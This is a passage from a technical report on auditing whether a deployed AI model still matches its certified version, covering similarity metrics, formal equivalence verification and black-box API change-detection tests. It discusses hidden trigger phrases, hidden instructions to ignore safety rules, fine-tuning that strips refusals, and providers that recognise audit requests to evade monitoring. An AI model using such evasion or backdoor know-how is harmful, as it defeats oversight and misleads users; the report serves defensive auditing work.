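The JRC study also considers a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA improves on error consistency by not counting two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and by using the probabilities that the models give to all the options of a multiple-choice question.

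For each question, the auditor multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if they gave the right option the same average probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂, as the real models do, and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. With m options per question,

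chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1)

and CAPA has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose every question has four options, both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8, and the observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653. CAPA is then (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. That looks low on a scale where 0 means the models are independent and 1 means they agree perfectly.

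A low score may not mean that a model's behaviour has changed, because some models score low even against exact copies of themselves. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the right option on every question and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other three. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² = 0.653, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so it scores 0 against itself. Another model with the same average of 0.8 would score 1 against itself if it were certain of the right answer on 80% of the questions and certain of a wrong one on the rest.

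Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 for models that are never completely certain. They accept this because they want confident agreement to score higher than hesitant agreement, which makes sense for comparing models from different developers. But Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest counting an altered model as distinct whenever its CAPA falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model above would count as distinct from itself. A regulator would need to calculate the reference model's CAPA against itself on the same questions and set the threshold relative to that score.

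An updated model can score higher than this baseline. Suppose a reference model always gives a probability of 0.8 to one of two options, and that option is right about three quarters of the time. The model scores about 0.30 against itself. If an update keeps the same preferred answers but makes the model completely certain of each one, the updated model scores about 0.53 against the reference. A score well above the baseline is therefore also evidence of a change, in this case towards overconfidence.

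The auditor could avoid these complications by giving each model's top answer a probability of 1 and all other options 0. An unchanged model whose answers don't vary then agrees with itself completely. But this version ignores most changes in confidence and treats a shift from 51% to 49% as a full disagreement. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, it also predicts models' behaviour in other settings less well.

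The recommended way to compute CAPA is to read the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B", and divide each by their total. This removes the probability that the model gives to other replies, but it could also hide a change that matters. If an updated model usually refuses to answer, and the labels share only 5% of the probability in the same proportions as before, CAPA won't change. The auditor should therefore also record the probability given to other replies.

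The main evidence that CAPA reflects more than test performance comes from an experiment with language models as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others, and found that the judges gave higher marks to models with which their CAPA was higher. The correlation averaged 0.84, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. The models were mostly separate ones rather than successive versions of one model, so the result is little guide to how small an update CAPA could detect.

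### Why the JRC study prefers profiles

Profiles and CAPA can lead to opposite conclusions. If an updated model gets different questions right but succeeds equally often at each level of difficulty, its profile will stay the same, while its CAPA could be low. If it answers every question as before up to some level of difficulty and then does far better on the next level, its profile will rise substantially, but its CAPA might still be high.

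Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles mainly because the law defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Comparing individual answers would require either a narrow set of tasks, which wouldn't represent the model's overall behaviour, or an impractically large number of benchmarks. They add that profiles have predicted performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and that regulators could reuse the tests needed to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

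These are good reasons for judging whether a company has in effect built a new general-purpose model, but they are weaker for judging whether January's safety report still applies, because a narrow change can invalidate it. Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves say that comparing answers suits cases where narrow changes matter, and that an auditor can choose questions from the domain of concern.

### Predicting the change from the size of the modification

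Testing two models thoroughly is expensive, so the study also considers proxies: the cost of the modification, the computation and data it used, the variety of that data, and its strength, such as the number of weights changed. A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour, and computation may often fail to do so. For example, quantizing a model takes almost no computation, but in experiments by De Sousa Trias and colleagues, quantizing an image classifier to 4 bits made it misclassify nearly every test image. Of these proxies, the study lists only strength as applying to quantization.

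For fine-tuning, the relationship depends on the method and on whether the change adds or removes something. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, trains a small set of added weights and takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that removing a skill or piece of knowledge is much easier than adding one. Safeguards may also be much easier to remove than to add.

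The study therefore proposes that regulators test the proxies first. Researchers would apply each common modification method to several models to different degrees, measure how far the capability profiles move, and set a proxy threshold only if the proxy predicts the movement well. For example, the study suggests quantizing GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. It only outlines this experiment, and all three models are several generations old, so a regulator would need results from newer ones.

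Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A developer with a pre-approved retraining plan therefore can't guarantee test results in advance, even if it promises to test every new version.

### Why distance is not risk

A model's capabilities can stay the same while its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with them, become more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work add propensities to the profile. Without them, the method can't detect whether a chatbot that knows how to make nerve agents has stopped refusing to explain how.

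Suppose one update makes the chatbot's style more formal, which changes the wording of all 1,000 test replies but harms nobody. Another update changes only ten replies, but all ten used to be refusals to help with weapons. Measured by the share of replies that changed, the harmless update is a hundred times as large as the dangerous one.

Small modifications can have unintended effects on a model's safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how fine-tuning can remove a language model's safety behaviour even if the training data contains nothing harmful. They think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this. A company that trains a chatbot on its customer-service records could unintentionally weaken the chatbot's refusals and see no drop in the quality of ordinary answers.

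The auditor could instead measure the certified property itself. If the certificate concerns refusals, the auditor can send both models the same forbidden requests and compare how often each refuses. This is hard to object to in principle, and using the same requests for both models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the reference model refuses 97% of such requests and the served model 96%. If the auditor tests each model on a separate set of 1,000 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. If both models receive the same 1,000 requests and differ on only ten, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

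Safety tests are themselves unreliable. Fraser and colleagues found that results varied widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combined safety prompts from several benchmarks, varied the evaluator that judged the answers, and found that the choice of either prompts or evaluator could change the conclusions about fine-tuning. An auditor should therefore keep the prompts, settings and evaluator fixed, and test the reference model several times to see how much its score varies without any update.

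The 2026 paper also argues for measuring capability alongside safety, which fine-tuning researchers often neglect. A model that has become too incoherent to give useful instructions may appear safer on a test of harmful answers, even though nobody would want to deploy it.

Targeted tests also cover only the properties someone thought to include. A test of refusals would not have caught the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A general measure of distance might have caught it, but couldn't have shown whether the change was harmful. So targeted tests are the better basis for passing or failing a model, while a general distance, like a similarity score for internal activity, helps the auditor decide where to test further.

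### What a sample of inputs can rule out

Suppose the auditor sends n randomly chosen inputs to both models and finds no disagreement. If the models disagree on a share p of such inputs, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of disagreement is below roughly 3/n. A single disagreement in the sample would raise this limit to about 4.7/n.

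With 3,000 inputs and no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.1%. For a service that answers ten million requests a day, this still allows up to 10,000 disagreements daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million inputs without a disagreement.

The calculation assumes independent inputs. If the auditor makes 3,000 prompts by filling different names into 30 templates, the test may be little more informative than one with 30 prompts. The calculation also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Models that agree on ordinary English conversations could still disagree to any extent in Thai, and models that agree on the random noise used by Farmahinifarahani and Lopes could do so on real images.

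Deliberate misuse makes this worse because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If the served model has a hidden trigger phrase, anyone who knows the phrase can set off the misbehaviour every time, even if the auditor's limit on the average rate of misbehaviour is correct.

### Proving agreement on every input

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains the difference: a test checks one input, while verification proves a property for every input in a specified region. To compare two networks f and f′, the auditor chooses a region X and a tolerance ε, and tries to prove that

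|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

A solver either proves that no input in X breaks this limit or finds a counterexample, which gives the auditor a specific input on which the models differ. The proof covers every input in X, including rare triggers.

To compare two networks with a verifier built for one, an auditor can join them into a single network that takes one input and returns both outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such a "Siamese" network to check whether a small part of a model reproduces the output of the whole. But a verifier that calculates the range of each output separately can lose information about how closely the two are related. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that two leading tools of the time struggled to prove even that two identical networks were the same.

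A network with one neuron shows why. Let f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), let a compressed version be f′(x) = ReLU(1.98x − 1), and let x lie between 0 and 1. The output of f ranges from 0 to 1 and that of f′ from 0 to 0.98. From these ranges alone, the verifier can prove only that the outputs differ by at most 1. If it instead subtracts the inputs to the two ReLUs, it gets 0.02x, which is at most 0.02. ReLU can't increase the gap between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.02.

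Differential verification applies this idea to whole networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describe a tool called VeryDiff, which works roughly as follows:

1. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.
2. At each layer, the tool calculates the possible range of every neuron in both networks. It also calculates the range of the difference between them, using the difference in their weights and the difference carried over from the previous layer.
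3. If a neuron's value before ReLU is always positive or always negative in the region, the tool can treat ReLU exactly. Otherwise it uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain all the possible results but may also contain impossible ones.
4. If the final difference is within ε, the proof is complete. If not, the tool splits the region in half and tries again on each part.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through this method for two copies of one small network. The calculated difference between their outputs is exactly zero, which proves the copies equivalent.

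Verification gets difficult because each neuron whose value can be positive or negative doubles the number of patterns a solver may have to consider. 300 such neurons give about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Solvers can often rule out many at a time, but in the worst case, checking whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer is as hard as checking whether their outputs are equal within a tolerance. Teuber and colleagues prove that it too is coNP-complete.

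VeryDiff still outperformed the general verifier α,β-CROWN at proving equivalence. The researchers compared networks with pruned versions of themselves, some of which they had also trained further. The table shows how many cases each tool settled.

| Task of the networks | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by VeryDiff | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
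| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 |
| Classifying particle jets at CERN | 77 | 18 | Not compared | Not compared |

The first two rows concern outputs that match within a tolerance, but two models can meet that condition and still make different decisions. If one model gives "approve" 0.51 and "refuse" 0.49, and the other gives the reverse, each output differs by only 0.02 but the applicant gets the opposite answer. For a classifier, a proof that the top answers always match would be more useful, because both models would then have exactly the same error rate on any mix of inputs in the region. But Teuber and colleagues note that such a proof is usually impossible for large regions, because pruning almost always changes some answers.

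For the particle classifiers, they therefore required the same top answer only on inputs where the reference model's confidence was at least δ. This requirement allows changes in borderline cases and assumes that the reference model's confidence is trustworthy. It can also cover very few inputs. For three of the networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the reference model was at least 99.99999% confident.

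*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, by certifying that the outputs stay within ε for at least a chosen share of the inputs in a region. For a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, it certified 99.99% agreement while every pixel varied by up to 0.032 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four layers, this average limit was about 0.017. The method assumes a distribution of inputs around a given image, so it brings back part of the problem with sampling.

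The guarantees can also be much weaker than necessary. In an example from Li and colleagues, their method certifies that two outputs stay within the tolerance for at least 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method. Because the input in this example is a single number, the share can be calculated directly from the same limits on the difference, which gives at least 77.8%. A compressed model may therefore fail to get such a certificate because of the method used to check it.

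Reusing an earlier proof could reduce the computation needed to verify each new version. *MUC-G4* (2025) keeps the combinations of neuron states that a solver ruled out for the original network and checks whether they are still impossible after compression. This worked better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, because quantization preserved more of the pattern of which neurons were active. According to the paper, overall performance may be unsatisfactory, partly because of the basic solver it used.

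These equivalence proofs cover networks with hundreds or a few thousand neurons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes going beyond a few million neurons as a challenge even when verifying properties of a single network. An auditor can therefore hope for a proof about a compressed collision-avoidance network, but not about a fine-tuned chatbot's behaviour on every possible prompt.

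For language models, researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether two programs that run the same weights perform the same computation. For example, an auditor might test a model with the Transformers library while the provider serves it with vLLM, which is faster. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two such programs. It runs both, finds intermediate results that match within a tolerance, and tries to establish a general rule that explains each match. Once it has shown that two steps are equivalent, it can also treat later steps as equivalent if they use those steps' results in the same way.

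Zhan and colleagues report that Emerge established equivalence for correct pairs of programs and was practical to run. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones, which the developers confirmed. However, it proves only some of its rules with a solver. It relies on randomised tests for steps whose inner workings it can't analyse, including vLLM's combined attention operation, so the overall result is not a full proof. Because the method starts from the same weights in both programs, it can show that faster software preserves an audited model's behaviour, but it can't show that fine-tuning or quantization preserves it.

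## Testing a deployed model through its interface

Emerge needs access to both programs, but a regulator or customer can usually only send prompts and read replies through the provider's interface. Even an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, because it normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A single different reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and an outsider has to compare collections of replies.

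### Comparing two samples

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. One sample comes from the interface today, and the other comes from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same interface in the past. The null hypothesis is that every possible reply to a prompt has the same probability in both cases. The test measures the difference between the samples and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

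Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 50 times in January to name a colour, and it answers "blue" 30 times and "red" 20 times. In June it answers "blue" 18 times out of 50. To run a permutation test, the auditor pools all 100 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and repeats the split many times. The groups differ by at least 12 blues, the observed difference, in about 3% of the splits, so the p-value is about 0.03.

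The auditor chooses a significance level in advance, which is the rate of false alarms when the model hasn't changed. The same result can count as a change at the 5% level but not at 1%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given kind. A stricter level reduces both false alarms and power. The auditor can increase power by collecting more replies.

A model can pass because the test was weak. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial "shadow" interfaces with the official models they claimed to offer. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that an interface faithfully serves the claimed model, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

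Four recent tests differ mainly in what they require.

| Test | What the interface must return | What the auditor compares it with | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | A trusted copy's replies, or earlier replies from the same interface | Substitution, fine-tuning, many kinds of quantization |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A trusted copy on the auditor's own computer | Substitution, fine-tuning, hidden instructions, some quantization |
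| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Earlier log probabilities from the same interface | Very small changes to the weights |
| Border inputs | One token of text | Earlier replies from the same interface | Very small changes to the weights |

### Distances between sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two samples as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as scraps of Wikipedia text for the model to continue. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the reference and from the interface.
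2. Measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average this similarity over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the interface sample, and pairs with one reply from each.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Calculate a p-value, either with a permutation test or by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference.

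If both samples come from the same model, replies are as similar across samples as within them, so the distance is close to zero. If two replies from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but two replies from different samples match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

In simulations with five models and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarked text. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It also detected a lightly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without knowing what the training data was about.

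In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. They accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection.

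A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs were far apart because both models failed in different ways.

### Where a reply ranks

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one reply per prompt from the interface. The auditor's trusted copy does the rest of the work:

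1. Send an ordinary user prompt to the interface and keep its reply.
2. Generate 100 replies to the same prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score all 101 replies. For each token, find its rank in the trusted copy's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable token first. Average the logarithms of these ranks.
4. Record what share of the trusted copy's replies score lower than the interface's reply, breaking ties at random.
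5. Repeat with 100 prompts and test whether the recorded shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the interface runs the same model as the trusted copy, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, because it is one more draw from the same distribution. A substitute tends to produce tokens that are unlikely under the trusted copy either more or less often than the trusted copy does, so its replies cluster in part of the ranking.

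Zhu and colleagues compared this test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 requests. They varied the share of replies that came from an altered model between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
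| Mistral 7B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models, quantized to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (Gemma and Mistral) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

A test that could not tell the models apart would still score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate, so both tests were close to useless for detecting 8-bit quantization. They were much better at detecting hidden instructions, which matter more to a safety regulator.

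The rank-based test was also less sensitive to a harmless formatting difference. Hugging Face's interface left out the space at the start of each Mistral reply, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing, which compares replies character by character, flagged the endpoint in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, that fell to 21% of trials. The rank-based test flagged the endpoint in 19% of trials with the space still missing.

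The main limitation is that the test requires a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can download Llama or Gemma, but they can't run this test on a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

### Tracking log probabilities

Text reveals little about small changes in a model's probabilities. Suppose a model's chance of answering "yes" falls from 60% to 58%. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 9,500 answers from before the change and 9,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An interface that returns log probabilities shows the drop directly, as a change in the log probability of "yes" from −0.511 to −0.545, although these figures contain some numerical noise.

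Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average the noise away. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, needs no trusted copy:

1. Send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and save the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this several times.
2. Do the same later.
3. Calculate each token's average log probability in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that list.
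4. Average the absolute differences between the two periods over all the tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain the result.

For example, if one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.35 and another's from −2.00 to −1.90, the test statistic is (0.15 + 0.10)/2, or 0.125.

The researchers also built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change such tests can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise, to varying degrees. Five models of up to 8 billion weights gave 290 variants. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen changed case above an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The costs are for hourly testing at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

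| Test | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two tests overlap considerably, so logprob tracking's lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but it clearly costs less, by a factor of more than 2,000. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper partly because many of the TinyChange variants differ very little from the original.

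Logprob tracking could reliably detect when about one weight in a thousand had been deleted, either randomly or selectively, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Most interfaces don't return the log probabilities that the method needs. In a test of every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 710 endpoints answered and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

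### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Border inputs make small changes visible in text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short prompts to which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. They then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, as low as possible. If only tokens A and B are in contention and A's raw score exceeds B's by g, then at temperature T

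probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are tied, A has a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. If an update then raises A's score by 0.05, A's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01. More generally, the paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect with a tied prompt and nearly impossible to detect with any other.

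The procedure is simple:

1. At the lowest temperature, send many one-token prompts three times each. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each and record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each border input three times.
4. For each input, add up the absolute changes in the tokens' shares and halve the total. Average the results over the five inputs and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

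Rounding makes exact ties common, although in theory they should almost never occur. Border inputs were found for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

A single border input is unreliable with only three replies. If an unchanged model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, all three replies will be the same 25% of the time, and an auditor who raises an alarm whenever one token is absent will raise a false one. Averaging over five inputs reduces false alarms, as does waiting to see whether the difference persists.

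### What the monitors found

Logprob tracking costs so little that Chauvin and colleagues could run it every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each 24 hours of data with the next 24 hours. They flagged a suspected change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with published weights, whose users might expect stability. The endpoints at Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, while the 19 at OpenAI showed no changes. Nobody confirmed what had happened. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

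The monitor compares data from consecutive days, so it can miss a series of small updates. To catch these, an auditor would also have to compare the latest data with data saved at the time of the audit.

The researchers used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. One matches a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Software that requested the old model kept running but got answers from the new, larger one. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that providers should always disclose changes to models or infrastructure so that users can check whether their applications still work.

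### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

A monitor that tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At a significance level of 1%, it raises about 88 false alarms a year if the endpoint never changes. Across 189 such endpoints, there would be more than 16,000 false alarms a year. If real changes were as frequent as the suspected changes in the field study, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, roughly 99 out of 100 alarms would be false.

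To limit false alarms to one per endpoint every ten years, the auditor would need a stricter significance level of about 0.001%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce p-values that small, so the test would need at least a hundred times as many shuffles.

The threshold of 12 standard deviations avoids this problem but has no known false-alarm rate, because the noise may not follow a normal distribution. In the field data, the rate was at most 0.86 false alarms per endpoint per year, which assumes that all 37 suspected changes were false. The strict threshold also makes the monitor less sensitive. The AUC of 0.915 describes the test statistic without this threshold, so the field monitor probably missed many changes as small as those in TinyChange.

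Another solution is to accumulate evidence over time, as *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does with e-values. An e-value works like the stake in a fair bet that the model has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new test multiplies it up or down. If the model hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

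Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first tokens of the replies with a baseline. In controlled trials it detected almost every change at the next check and raised no false alarms, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The mathematical guarantee requires each test to be fair given the results of the earlier ones. Comparing every new sample with the same baseline may violate this condition, because an unrepresentative baseline would distort all the tests in the same direction.

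*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) also uses e-values, but its null hypothesis is that the provider is cheating. Some providers charge more when a model reasons for longer. The test sends pairs of requests, one with the paid level of reasoning and one control. If the provider secretly treats both requests alike, neither reply has an advantage, so evidence of honesty builds up only if the paid replies are consistently better. The test certified 20 of 27 models, with a fixed limit on the chance of certifying a cheating provider.

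That arrangement suits certification better, because a weak test then leads to no certificate instead of an undeserved pass. In a similar test of model identity, the auditor would assume that the served model differs from the reference by more than a stated tolerance, and would certify the model only after collecting enough evidence against that assumption. Without a tolerance, no number of replies would be enough, because the true difference could always be smaller than the test can measure.

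### Honest variation and partial substitution

A dishonest provider could answer most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *API-TAIL* that this is hard to detect because honest providers also differ from each other. Providers choose their own temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repeating words, usually without documenting them. An auditor who accepts only one exact configuration will therefore accuse honest providers, but an auditor who accepts every configuration may miss the substitute.

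Mei and colleagues recalibrated adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to allow for this variation. With 200 requests, neither test detected a provider that substituted another model in 10% of its answers. Their own test uses a trusted copy to calculate how surprising each reply is. It then finds the temperature at which the batch looks most typical and counts the replies that are still very surprising. An honest provider's settings tend to change how surprising all the replies are, whereas a substitute model adds a few that stand out at any temperature.

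On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, for less than 16 cents in fees per audit. But even with 400 requests, it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and giving long answers. This is a serious gap for an auditor checking whether a provider is still using an older version.

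The result also depends on which settings the auditor accepts. When the accepted settings did not include repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short replies.

An auditor can check a reseller of a closed model by comparing its service with the developer's official interface. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask both services to make simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the distribution of answers can help identify the model. With five questions and 250 requests, which cost less than five cents in the cases they priced, the method detected most substitutions in which one of 16 models was completely replaced by another. It can show that a reseller's service differs from the developer's, but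 not that the developer's own model has stayed the same since an audit.

### What a detected change leaves open

An alarm shows that the distribution of replies has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause, which may be new weights, a new system prompt, a different routing rule or new hardware. Together AI's redirect changed the whole model. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

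Miao and colleagues state that such a test can't distinguish model substitution from other changes in how a provider serves the model. In their experiments, some unchanged models failed the test after a minor change of settings. Ristea and Mavroudis add that these tests are mostly designed to detect a provider that swaps models, but a provider may change the service and still sincerely regard it as the same model.

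In an experiment described on an online forum in 2026, a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview by two routes through OpenRouter. Both routes returned the same dated version string, but the model complied with 27% of the requests on one route and 2% on the other. Earlier requests through OpenRouter under that string had produced compliance rates as high as 57%.

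The researcher couldn't establish whether the routes differed in weights, hidden instructions or configuration, and the route names came from OpenRouter itself. The evidence is one person's forum post about one model, mostly with a single reply per prompt, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. The gap did persist when the researcher repeated 20 of the prompts five times on each route. A gap of that size matters for the regulator's question about January's safety report, whatever its cause, because a report on the second route would badly mislead users of the first.

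An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause. In one case from the logprob monitoring, the probabilities at the provider Chutes stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. With published weights, the auditor can also run likely alternatives, such as a quantized copy or the original with a different system prompt, and see which best matches the new replies. Miao and colleagues do something similar with stored fingerprints of other models. These comparisons cover only the candidates the auditor thought of, so confirming the cause still requires the provider's records.

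An alarm, like a similarity score, is most useful as a prompt for further tests. The auditor can repeat the refusal tests from the original audit and ask the provider for its change log. If the model now refuses less often, the auditor can act on that finding before anyone identifies the cause.

### Providers that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that can recognise the tests can defeat them by serving the certified model to the auditor and a different one to other users. The risk is greatest for tests that repeat a fixed set of unusual prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. Those risks may deter an established company, but they are not a technical safeguard.

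The rank-based test does the most to prevent a provider from recognizing its requests. It takes its prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once, so its requests should resemble ordinary traffic. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a provider could still identify them, especially by looking for patterns across prompts. Even if the provider can't identify the requests, the test lacks the statistical power to detect substitution when it is rare enough.

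*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of test and concludes that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider. Log probabilities were the most informative evidence in its comparison, but a provider can stop returning them. Stronger assurance would require secure hardware or cryptographic proofs, and both need the provider's cooperation.

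## Proving which weights produced an output

A cooperating provider can commit to the audited weights and later supply evidence that those weights produced a particular answer. The auditor then doesn't have to infer from a sample of replies which model is running. Several kinds of evidence are available, and they differ in the resources they require and in whom the auditor has to trust.

### Hashes and signatures

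A provider can commit to a set of weights by publishing a secure hash of the weight file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but it ties the provider to them, because nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If the auditor computed the hash from the file it tested, anyone who later has a file can check whether it is the audited one.

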